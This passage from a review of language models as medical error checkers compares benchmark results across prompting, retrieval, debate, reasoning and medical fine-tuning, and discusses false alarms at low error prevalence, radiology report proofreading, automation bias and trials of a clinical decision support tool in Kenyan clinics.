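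Larger models didn't always do better outside English either. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama had a both-correct rate 19 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter one on the English *MedErrBench* texts, but one point lower on the Chinese texts. Buyers who need a checker for Chinese therefore can't assume that a larger model with better English results will do better.

### Japanese and English exam cases

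Iwase and colleagues found that 16 of 17 model configurations also located a smaller share of the errors in the Japanese part of MedRECT than in the English part. GPT-5 located 84% in Japanese and 96% in English, and GPT-4.1 located 53% in Japanese and 73% in English. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, which located 42% in both.

Iwase and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because the texts come from different exams and contain different mixes of errors. Filtering probably matters at least as much, because only the Japanese part had its easy texts removed. Models have also had longer to learn the English exam questions, which are several years older.

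The mix of errors is easier to adjust for. Among diagnosis errors, which are common in both parts, GPT-5 located 91% in Japanese and 99% in English, and GPT-4.1 located 55% and 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better in Japanese (92%) than in English (90%). Iwase and colleagues also gave each of eight error types equal weight, and most models still scored lower in Japanese. The equal-weight comparison is shaky because the English part has only one error in taking a patient's history, two in physical findings and three in drug doses.

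Some Japanese cases test skills that the English part hardly covers. In one, an 80-year-old woman dying of lung cancer tells a visiting doctor that she wants to end it all, and the doctor asks which physical symptom distresses her most. According to the answer key, the doctor should instead acknowledge her distress and ask about her feelings. The doctor's question counts as a history-taking error, and GPT-5 located only 10 of the 22 errors of this type. Its lower Japanese score therefore partly reflects difficulty with conversations like this one, which might be just as hard in English. Translating both parts of MedRECT and testing the same models on all four versions would show much more clearly how much the language itself matters.

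## How prompts, references, extra reasoning and medical training change the results

A hospital or publisher can try to improve a model's error detection by rewriting the prompt, adding solved examples or reference texts, making the model reason for longer, or switching to a model with medical training. Each of these changes has raised scores in at least one study.

Some of them make the model better at telling wrong texts from correct ones, while others mostly move its threshold for reporting an error.

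### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Myles and colleagues improved MEDEC's standard prompt with an existing method called Genetic-Pareto, or GEPA. It automates the process of trying a prompt, looking at what went wrong and changing the wording, which a person would otherwise do by hand. One model checks texts, and a reflector model, which can be the same model, rewrites the checker's prompt.

1. The checker works through a small batch of MEDEC's 2,189 exam-based training texts with the current prompt.
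2. A program writes feedback on each verdict. If the text contains an error, the feedback includes the faulty sentence and its correction.
3. The reflector reads the checker's answers and the feedback, then revises the prompt.
4. The program tries the new prompt on 574 validation texts, which the reflector never sees. It keeps every prompt that beats the others on at least one text, so a prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it solves a case that the rest miss. Later revisions can borrow from it.
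5. After many rounds, the researchers take the prompt with the best validation score and run it on the test texts.

The search for an optimised prompt takes many model calls but happens only once. After that, checking a text takes a single call. The table compares the accuracy of the standard and optimised prompts.

| Model (all 2025) | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
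| GPT-5 | 72.0% → 81.6% | 57.6% → 72.9% | 66.9% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2% → 70.0% | 53.4% → 67.1% | 57.8% → 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5% → 67.3% | 55.3% → 70.1% | 60.6% → 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% → 64.2% | 53.0% → 57.6% | 54.4% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% → 52.1% | 52.2% → 50.3% | 53.9% → 51.5% |

GPT-5 scored about one point below the better of MEDEC's two doctors and seven points above the other. The three largest models improved more on hospital notes than on exam cases, although the prompt search used only exam cases. A hospital without thousands of labelled notes might therefore be able to use a prompt that someone else optimised.

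GPT-5's winning prompt contains little medical information. It includes the facts that an infection of the heart's right-sided valves usually comes from *Staphylococcus aureus* and that an inflamed urethra with no visible bacteria suggests chlamydia. GPT-5 could almost certainly have produced both without the prompt. Much of the rest consists of instructions not to flag acceptable variations in practice or differences of style, and to concentrate on errors that would change a patient's care.

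Myles and colleagues attribute the drop in false alarms to these instructions, but they don't report removing single instructions to see which ones mattered. A better threshold could account for nearly all of the gain on exam-based texts. GPT-5 judged 81.6% of them correctly, close to the projection of about 80% with a midpoint threshold.

The results on hospital notes are harder to explain this way. If GPT-5 started out catching 96% of the errors in them, as it did in exam cases, a better threshold would have taken it to about 67%, not 72.9%. One of the new instructions may have helped. It tells the model not to treat formatting faults, such as "mm" and "Hg" on separate lines, as errors, and real notes presumably contain more of these faults than exam questions do.

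Simply telling a model to be cautious is less dependable. Zhang and Beheshti gave all 15 of their models the same conservative prompt, which changed the both-correct rate by up to 12.8 percentage points in either direction. On at least one test set, seven models went from flagging most texts to passing most. GEPA checks each revised prompt against validation texts, so it can drop one that overcorrects.

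A conservative prompt also makes models miss some errors, and better wording can't entirely prevent this. A model that accepts any reasonable next step will tend to miss debatable errors, such as MEDEC's stool test in place of an endoscopy.

### Showing the model similar solved cases

Ahmed and colleagues kept the instructions the same and added solved examples. They converted every training text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the ten texts closest in meaning to the one under review, and put them into the prompt with their answers. For comparison, they tried examples chosen at random. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on all 925 test texts. The share of errors flagged is calculated from the other two figures.

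| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Errors flagged | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 64% | 27.7% |
| One random | 70.2% | 67% | 26.9% |
| Ten random | 71.2% | 67% | 24.4% |
| One similar | 71.7% | 69% | 25.2% |
| Ten similar | 72.9% | 67% | 21.1% |

With ten similar examples, GPT-4.1 raised 30 fewer false alarms and caught about 14 more errors than with none, so the examples must have done more than make the model more cautious. Random examples reduced false alarms half as much, perhaps because any ten solved examples give the model some idea of what the annotators counted as an error.

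GPT-5 raised more false alarms to begin with. Its published results imply that it flagged about 55% of the correct texts with ten random examples and 48% with ten similar ones, and that it missed only four more errors with the similar examples. All nine models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were more accurate with similar examples than with random ones, by between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points. Their abstract describes a relative cut in false alarms of about 15%. In absolute terms, GPT-4.1's rate fell by 3.3 percentage points when similar examples replaced random ones.

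The gain depends on how well the search measures similarity. OpenAI's embedding model produced the lists of numbers used in the search. With three alternative models in its place, GPT-4.1's accuracy was between 69.6% and 71.1%, no better than with random examples. Two of the three alternatives had been built for biomedical text.

It is hard to tell whether a similar case gives the model medical knowledge or only shows it what the annotators count as an error. If the text and a retrieved case both concern gout, the model can copy a fact from the case. A retrieved case that describes an ordinary treatment and is labeled "CORRECT" teaches the model not to flag ordinary treatments as errors.

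### Giving the model reference texts

Reference texts supply facts more directly. He and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and XiaoYi check MedFact in three ways: without references, with the three most relevant texts from MedFact's own sources, and with three from authoritative sources such as journals and clinical guidelines. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

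| Model and references | Errors located | Correct texts flagged | Localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, none | 802 | 792 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1, same sources | 816 | 519 | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-R1, authoritative sources | 748 | 598 | 0.622 |
| XiaoYi, none | 743 | 398 | 0.676 |
| XiaoYi, same sources | 753 | 325 | 0.705 |
| XiaoYi, authoritative sources | 719 | 329 | 0.683 |

With reference texts from MedFact's own sources, DeepSeek-R1 raised a third fewer false alarms and located slightly more errors. Its balanced accuracy at detection rose from 58% to 69%. Without the references, using the best threshold for flagging a text as wrong would have raised that accuracy only to about 63%, so the references must have made the model better at distinguishing wrong texts from correct ones.

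The authoritative sources also reduced false alarms, but both models located fewer errors with them than with no references. He and colleagues attribute this drop to a mismatch in relevance. Suppose an article gives a slightly wrong normal range for potassium. An encyclopaedia entry that states the right range would contradict the error. A guideline on kidney failure may mention potassium repeatedly without giving the range, so nothing in it contradicts the error. Because the two texts agree on everything else, the model may take the article as confirmed.

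The good result with MedFact's own sources may somewhat overstate how well models do with references. The reference collection had 6,405 texts, the same number that remained after the first filter, before the researchers selected the test texts. Unless they excluded each test text's source, a search could return the article that the test text paraphrased. If experts had corrected that article, it would nearly reveal the answer. A publisher checking a new article will often have no reference that similar.

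Access to consumer health websites improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly on MEDEC. *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate* (Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz, 2025) tested the model on a balanced sample of 500 exam-based texts. With solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, it judged 69.7% correctly. This rose to 70.2% when it could also fetch pages from WebMD, and to 72.6% with pages from the Mayo Clinic's site instead. On 500 texts, chance could easily produce either difference. The tool also passed on at most 2,000 characters of a page, so it could have cut off the relevant paragraph.

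### Debates between models

Another approach is to have several copies of a model, called agents, discuss each text. He et al. tested two such systems on MedFact. In multi-agent debate (MAD), the agents debate over several rounds until they agree. MDAgents adjusts the number of agents to the difficulty of the text. The table also includes results with same-source references and with MedPrompt, which combines similar solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote over several answers.

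| Method | DeepSeek-R1: errors flagged | DeepSeek-R1: correct texts flagged | XiaoYi: errors flagged | XiaoYi: correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 91% | 75% | 76% | 38% |
| MedPrompt | 90% | 69% | 79% | 36% |
| Same-source references | 87% | 49% | 78% | 31% |
| MAD | 96% | 84% | 82% | 53% |
| MDAgents | 98% | 83% | 85% | 56% |

Multi-agent debate made both models more likely to report errors. With debate, XiaoYi caught 64 more errors but raised about 160 more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy fell from 69% to 65%. Recall rose and precision fell in all five models that He et al. tested with debate.

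They suggest that objections accumulate because an agent adds something to the debate by proposing a new error, but not by agreeing that a correct text is correct. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by having one agent defend the text.

Maiga and colleagues got a much better result on MEDEC by having two GPT-4o agents debate whether a note contained an error. One agent could consult the Mayo Clinic's site and the other WebMD. Each wrote an argument of up to 300 words, then replied to the other. A GPT-4o judge gave the verdict based on the arguments, without seeing the note or the websites. This system judged 78.8% of the 500 texts correctly, compared with 66% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt.

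Of the 12.8 points gained, 3.7 came from solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, and at most 2.9 from a single website. The other six or so came from adding the second website, the debate and the judge. New information can't explain all of the benefit, because a simpler group of four agents built with the AutoGen software reached 74.6%, which was not statistically significantly different from the full debate's result (p = 0.157). The debate cost about $30 for the 500 texts, compared with $5 for a single agent.

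A later system with nearly the same design did much worse. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also gave one agent material from the Mayo Clinic and another material from WebMD, and kept the note out of the judge's prompt. It added a search over about 146,000 stored passages and let the judge's verdict draw on both collections. Its best version reached 69.1% on all 597 exam-based test texts. GPT-5 got 72.0% on the same texts with the standard prompt and no helpers.

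The two debate systems differ in their prompts and samples, so the cause of the ten-point gap is uncertain. One possibility is that You and colleagues guarded too strongly against false alarms. They argue that debates without evidence flag too much, so they told their agents to presume a note correct and added rules that can overturn a verdict of "error". Under one rule, phrases such as "should have ordered" count as signs of a gap in procedure, not an error, unless either agent has named both a wrong term and its replacement. But many of MEDEC's management errors are failures to order the right test, and management errors make up 31% of the errors in this test set.

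In *MedGuards*, two agents judge the text separately, each giving its reasons and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third agent reads both sets of reasons and decides. On MEDEC, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 58.9% to 71.3%, of DeepSeek-V3 from 53.3% to 68.1%, and of ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro from 69.6% to 77.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained only about one point.

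More than half of this improvement came from how each agent did its own check, rather than from resolving disagreements. The two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents disagreed on only 11.6% of the texts. In each of those, one agent was right and the other wrong, so even a perfect third agent could have beaten their average accuracy by only 5.8 points. The two agents must therefore have averaged at least 65.5% accuracy on their own, compared with 58.9% for the plain model. They may have done better because each had a separate prompt for detection and had to give reasons.

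The system also appears to have reduced false alarms, at least for DeepSeek-V3. If the plain model caught about 89% of the errors, as it did in Iwase and colleagues' test on exam cases, catching the rest would have added less than six points. The other nine or so points of improvement must then have come from flagging fewer correct texts. So using several agents doesn't always lead to over-criticism.

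In the successful systems, a separate agent weighed the arguments and made the final decision, or at least decided the disputed cases. In MAD, as He and colleagues describe it, the debaters themselves had to reach a consensus. That could be the main reason the results differed, but the texts, languages and base models differed too. Running all of these systems with one model on both MEDEC and MedFact, and reporting false alarms separately, would settle much of this.

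### More reasoning by a single model

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from Iwase and colleagues, who ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of errors it located from 48.0% to 72.5% in the Japanese part of MedRECT and from 73.3% to 83.5% in the English part. F1 for detection rose from 0.637 to 0.723 in Japanese and from 0.704 to 0.740 in English.

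The improvement was largest where the right choice depends on the details of the case. In Japanese, Qwen3-32B located 93% of wrongly chosen drugs, up from 43%, though there were only 30 such errors. For procedures, the share rose from 48% to 83%.

Beyond some point, more reasoning seems to help a model find suspicious sentences but not judge whether they are wrong. In English, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b located 79% of the errors at low reasoning effort and 93% at high effort, but its detection F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.759, most likely because it raised more false alarms.

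Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on MedFact, mainly in models without a built-in reasoning mode. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 61% of the wrong texts with the basic prompt and 76% when asked to reason first, but its false-alarm rate rose from 27% to 51%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had flagged so few texts with the basic prompt that the same change raised its balanced accuracy from 65% to 68%.

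He and colleagues also made two models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. The F1 for detection barely changed, going from 0.594 to 0.600 in one model and from 0.635 to 0.628 in the other. They report that the extra reasoning led the models to invent errors.

These results don't really conflict. An exam case contains clues that a model can combine by reasoning, such as a blood pressure that makes an operation unnecessary. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the normal range of a blood test. Qwen3's developers also trained it to reason before answering, which is different from interrupting a model that has already reached its conclusion.

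### Medical models and general ones

Developers often make a medical model by training a general one further on medical text. Zhang and Beheshti compared five such models with general models of about the same size. The table gives the models' both-correct rates, averaged over four test sets, and their net scores (both-correct minus inverted pairs).

| General model | Both correct | Net score | Medical model | Both correct | Net score |
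|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | 6 | MedGemma 27B | 23.1% | 17 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | 1 | MedGemma 4B | 15.0% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0% | 15 | UltraMedical 70B | 25.7% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.6% | 5 | UltraMedical 8B | 20.0% | 8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12.7% | 5 | MediPhi 4B | 10.7% | 3 |

The medical model did better in four of the five comparisons. MedGemma 27B's both-correct rate was more than double that of Gemma 3-27B, but a large part of this comes from its higher threshold for flagging errors. Gemma flagged 79% of the correct texts and MedGemma 44%. With the same ability but a midpoint threshold, Gemma's expected both-correct rate would have risen from 18% to 30%, most of the way to MedGemma's 34%. These expected rates assume independent verdicts, so they are higher than the observed ones. Medical training apparently improved the model's ability to detect errors,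 but its larger effect was to make the model flag fewer texts.

In Iwase and colleagues' tests, several general reasoning models beat all three medical models. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, the best medical model, located 62% of the errors in Japanese, and MedGemma 27B located 39%. Among the general models, Qwen3-32B located 73% with reasoning on, despite being less than half the size of HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, and GPT-5 located 84%.

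This doesn't contradict the matched comparison, because Iwase and colleagues did not test the general Gemma. Medical training can improve a model and still leave it well behind a stronger general one. In both studies, Qwen 3-32B would have been a better choice than MedGemma 27B for a hospital that must run a model on its own computers.

He et al. compare two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each with only 1,000 extra examples. The version trained on medical questions had a localisation F1 of 0.508 on MedFact, up from 0.444 for the original model. The version trained on general reasoning problems fell to 0.311. The subject of the reasoning training evidently matters, at least when the training is this brief.

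Iwase and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the error-detection task itself, using 7,977 Japanese and English examples. They used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. On the exam-based MEDEC texts, the trained model located 90.6% of the errors, compared with 76.7% and 64.6% for the two doctors. But it raised so many false alarms that it judged only 62.0% of the texts correctly, fewer than either doctor. Training hardly changed its detection F1 on the two parts of MedRECT. The model seems to have learned much more about where planted errors usually appear than about whether a particular sentence is wrong.

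### More knowledge or a different threshold

Relevant reference texts seem the most likely to add knowledge, since they improved DeepSeek-R1 by more than any change in its threshold for flagging errors could. Similar solved cases also improved GPT-4.1's judgment, though they may have taught it the annotators' standards as much as medicine. Medical training probably adds some knowledge too, while lowering the false-alarm rate. Built-in reasoning helps a model apply what it knows to the details of a case, but it adds no facts.

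The optimised prompt mostly changed GPT-5's threshold for flagging errors, but it still produced the largest gain of any change to a leading model. The debates on MedFact also changed the threshold, but they made models that already flagged too much flag even more.

A better prompt can correct a badly placed threshold for flagging errors, but once the threshold is right, moving it again won't help. On exam-based texts, GPT-5 now seems close to the best results that its ability to separate wrong texts from correct ones allows, so further improvement would have to come from better information or a better model. The obvious next experiment is to combine an optimised prompt with relevant references, which would be cheap to run on 2026 models.

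## Using a model as a safety check

In most error-detection tests, about half the texts contain an error. The share is probably much lower in a health publisher's archive or a hospital's radiology reports. Where errors are rare, most of the texts a checker flags will contain no error, even if it catches nearly every error.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

This effect was large when Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5 on MEDEC. With ten random solved examples in each prompt, the model flagged 455 of the 475 wrong texts (a sensitivity of about 96%) and passed about 203 of the 450 correct ones (a specificity of about 45%).

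The share of flags that are right (the precision) depends on these two rates and on the prevalence of errors, *p*:

precision = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The table shows the results of this formula for 1,000 texts, using GPT-5 and the more cautious GPT-4.1. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 76%.

| Wrong texts per 1,000 | Model | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
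|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | GPT-5 | 479 | 21 | 274 | 64% |
| 500 | GPT-4.1 | 337 | 163 | 122 | 73% |
| 50 | GPT-5 | 48 | 2 | 521 | 8% |
| 50 | GPT-4.1 | 34 | 16 | 232 | 13% |
| 10 | GPT-5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 543 | 1.7% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 242 | 2.7% |

When half the texts contain an error, almost two in three of GPT-5's flags are correct. When 5% of texts contain an error, about one in 12 flags is correct, and when 1% do, fewer than one in 50 are.

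Prevalence also affects which model is the better choice. For each error that GPT-5 catches and GPT-4.1 misses, GPT-5 raises about one extra false alarm when half the texts contain an error, but about 20 at 5% prevalence and more than 100 at 1%. If a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, catching each extra error adds about 100 minutes of review at 5% prevalence and nearly nine hours at 1%. The extra time could still be worthwhile for drug doses, but hardly for minor details in an encyclopaedia.

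A verdict of "no error" is more informative. If 5% of the 1,000 texts contain an error, GPT-5 would pass 431 texts, and only two of those would contain one. The chance that a text contains an error therefore falls from 5% to about 0.5% once GPT-5 has passed it. For GPT-4.1, it falls only to about 2%.

Doctors can have low precision too. The better of the two doctors tested in MEDEC caught about 81% of the errors and passed about 78% of the correct texts. If 5% of texts contained an error, only 16% of that doctor's flags would be right.

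If 5% of texts contain an error, GPT-5 would have to flag no more than about 5% of the correct texts for at least half its flags to be right. If 1% contain an error, the limit is about 1%. In Nusrat's test of planted calculation errors, models from late 2026 flagged at most 4% of correct calculations, which is within the 5% limit. It is not known whether they could do the same with ordinary medical prose.

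These figures hold only if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test, and they may not. Real errors differ from planted ones. The solved examples in the prompts also came from a collection in which 56% of the texts contain an error, which may have made the models more likely to report errors. Telling the models that errors are rare might reduce false alarms, but they would probably miss more errors.

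### Proofreading real radiology reports

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (June 2026), tried to cut false alarms in reports where nobody had planted errors. They took 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, with 250 each from X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The database listed all of these reports as free of errors. The researchers compared three versions of a checker:

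1. OpenAI's o3 read the whole report and, in a single prompt, looked for errors and tried to rule out false alarms.
2. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that costs a hundredth as much for the same amount of text, first reduced the report to its findings and impression. Then o3 did the same job as before.
3. After the same trimming, o3 listed possible errors in one prompt and re-examined them in a second.

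Two physicians checked every flag against the original report, and two radiologists made the final decision.

| Version | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6% | $9.72 |
| Trimming, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 8% | $6.85 |
| Trimming, then two prompts | 14 | 74 | 16% | $5.57 |

The third version found every error that the others found, and it wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the correct reports, compared with 18% for the first version. Both rates, like those in the other radiology studies that measured false alarms, are far below GPT-5's 55% on MEDEC.

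In one report, the liver had "normal morphology" but contained numerous lesions. The first two versions flagged this as a contradiction, although "normal morphology" describes only the liver's overall shape. The third version did not flag it. Of 30 false alarms that the researchers sampled from the third version, 16 were objections to acceptable wording and 13 were for conflicts that the report didn't support.

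Running the model costs far less than paying people to review its flags. Kim and colleagues put a US radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flag takes one minute to review, reviewing costs about $900 per 1,000 reports with the first version and $420 with the third. With the model's fee included, finding each real error then costs about $76 with the first version and $30 with the third. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the remaining false alarms are subtler and could take longer to dismiss.

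Five out of six flags from the best version were still wrong, and Kim and colleagues accept that this is too many for a busy department. Their count of false alarms includes typing mistakes and anything they could not confirm without the images, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. Nobody read the unflagged reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the extra steps. The third version's precision fell to 8% when the smaller o4-mini replaced o3. The researchers also tested all three versions on two collections of 300 chest X-ray reports, but found only two errors in each, too few for a useful comparison.

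### Checking against a source document

A checker can compare an AI-written summary or translation with the original. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested models mostly on this kind of check. Its collection, MedVAL-Bench, has 840 AI-written texts from six tasks, including summarising radiology findings, translating hospital records into Spanish and turning a doctor's conversation with a patient into a note. The researchers told the writing model how serious its errors should be, from harmless to dangerous. Twelve physicians then graded the texts from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk) without knowing those instructions.

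Grades 1 and 2 counted as safe, and grades 3 and 4 as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, flagged 83.5% of the unsafe texts and passed 86.1% of the safe ones, for an accuracy of about 85%. On MEDEC, it classified only 58% of the texts correctly.

Aali and colleagues also developed a training method that requires no grades from physicians. One model writes a clean text and a deliberately damaged one, and a second model estimates how badly each is damaged. The researchers keep only the pairs where this estimate matches the intended damage, and train a checker on them. The method helped small models most. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B went from passing 64% of the safe texts to passing 75%, while still flagging about 84% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o's accuracy did not improve on the safe-or-unsafe question, but its accuracy on MEDEC rose to 63%.

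A source document is likely to make checking easier. If a summary changes a patient's potassium result, the model can find the error by comparing the summary with the original report, without remembering the normal range. The standard is also clearer, because a summary should report the treatment the doctor chose even if another doctor would have chosen differently. The model therefore has less reason to flag debatable decisions.

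But the results on one of the six tasks suggest that the source document explains only part of the gap. In that task, the AI answered a question about medication, so the checker had only the question and its own knowledge to check the answer against. On the full four-grade scale, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.60 on this task and 0.55 across all the tasks. If having a source were the main advantage, GPT-4o should have done worse without one.

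Two other differences from MEDEC probably matter. A MedVAL text could contain several errors, and those with the highest risk grade had more than three on average, which makes detection easier. A checker could also ignore trivial errors without losing accuracy, because the physicians graded texts with only trivial errors as safe. A fairer test would give a model the same text with a single error twice, once with the source document and once without.

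Even with this better performance, about three in four of GPT-4o's flags would be wrong if only 5% of AI-written summaries were unsafe.

### Clinicians can miss errors too

Hospitals often plan for a clinician to make the final decision, which helps only if the clinician notices the AI's errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each draft before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

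In a simulated study summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors in AI-drafted patient messages, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study was small, but it suggests that a second check on AI drafts could be useful.

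A checker's mistakes can also mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

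Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias might read a text less carefully after an error checker passes it, or change a true sentence because the checker flagged it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which mistaken alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall.

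### A checker in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive evidence on a checker in daily use comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool runs GPT-4o in the background as a clinical officer fills in the patient's record. Whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the model returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

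The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had it, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The published results imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, and a diagnostic error in about 35%. Checking is much easier at these rates than with radiology reports, because there are fewer correct decisions to flag by mistake. Some of the errors were debatable. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

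The physicians' ratings also give a rough idea of how much each colour meant:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were considerably more likely when the model's verdict was red. But a third of the visits with a green verdict on treatment still had a treatment error. The colours gave no useful information about errors in the choice of tests.

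Much of the work went into getting people to act on the warnings. Early versions gave red warnings when the notes lacked details of a patient's history that clinicians there rarely record, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. In another early version, acknowledging one warning could trigger the next. In the first month of the rollout, officers with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those in the comparison group, for whom the tool ran without showing its warnings. Penda then introduced coaching, local champions and individual performance figures. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%.

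Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Among patients reached by phone, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In a later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients seen by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't establish a benefit. Its results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

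The tool did improve the written record. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had used it. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in 28% of cases.

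So in these clinics, how people responded to the alerts may have limited the tool's benefit more than the quality of the alerts did. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so a clinic with weaker supervision might benefit more.

### A filter before human review

A publisher or hospital could run the checker first and have a person read only the flagged texts. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, but too many of them may lead the reviewer to dismiss flags without thinking. A missed error is more serious because nobody reads the text again.

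This arrangement saves reading time but doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles contain an error and the reviewer is as good as the better MEDEC doctor. The reviewer would catch about 40 of the errors by reading every article. If GPT-5 filtered the articles first, the reviewer would read only 569 of them but would catch about 39 errors, because GPT-5 would miss some errors and the reviewer would miss others. The filtered review could catch more if the flags directed the reviewer to the right sentence.

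To catch more errors reliably, the reviewer would have to read everything and use the checker's flags as a second opinion. A missed error then does little harm, unless the reviewer has started to rely on the checker. This is the safest way to use an imperfect checker, but it saves the least work.

### An automatic gate on publication

An automatic gate publishes or blocks each text based on the checker's output, without human review. If 5% of articles contained an error, GPT-5, performing as it did on MEDEC, would block more than half of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 would block about a quarter of the correct articles and let a third of the errors through. Readers would miss correct health information, perhaps including urgent safety advice.

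Writers would also have to revise blocked texts until they passed. Models often flag a text even after someone has corrected it, so the easiest way to get it published might be to alter or delete a true sentence. Repeated attempts would also make any remaining errors more likely to be ones the checker can't recognise.

Letting a model block text automatically makes more sense when a mistaken block does little harm. If a chatbot checks its own answer before the user sees it, a false alarm might only delay the reply by a few seconds while the chatbot writes another. Automatic blocking could also suit a narrow task with a definite answer, such as a dose calculation, where the latest models raise few false alarms. Even then, a person should probably review any blocked calculation.

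### A lay reader asking whether an article is true

A lay reader usually can't tell a good objection from a bad one, so they may accept whatever answer the model gives. If GPT-5 performed as it did on MEDEC, it would report errors in five or six of every ten correct articles. A person with high blood pressure could come to distrust sound advice about their tablets and might stop taking them. Over time, they could also lose confidence in a health service whose leaflets are nearly always right.

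A missed error is harmful in a different way. People probably ask about an article because they already have doubts, and a verdict of "no error" could remove a justified doubt. The model will also often fail to mention a missing warning.

The reliability of a model's verdict depends heavily on where the article comes from. If half the posts on a forum contained an error, almost two-thirds of GPT-5's flags would be correct, and a post it passed would have about a 9% chance of containing an error. If GPT-5 flagged a leaflet from a source with a 1% error rate, the reader would usually do better to trust the leaflet. Few readers are likely to account for the source's error rate themselves.

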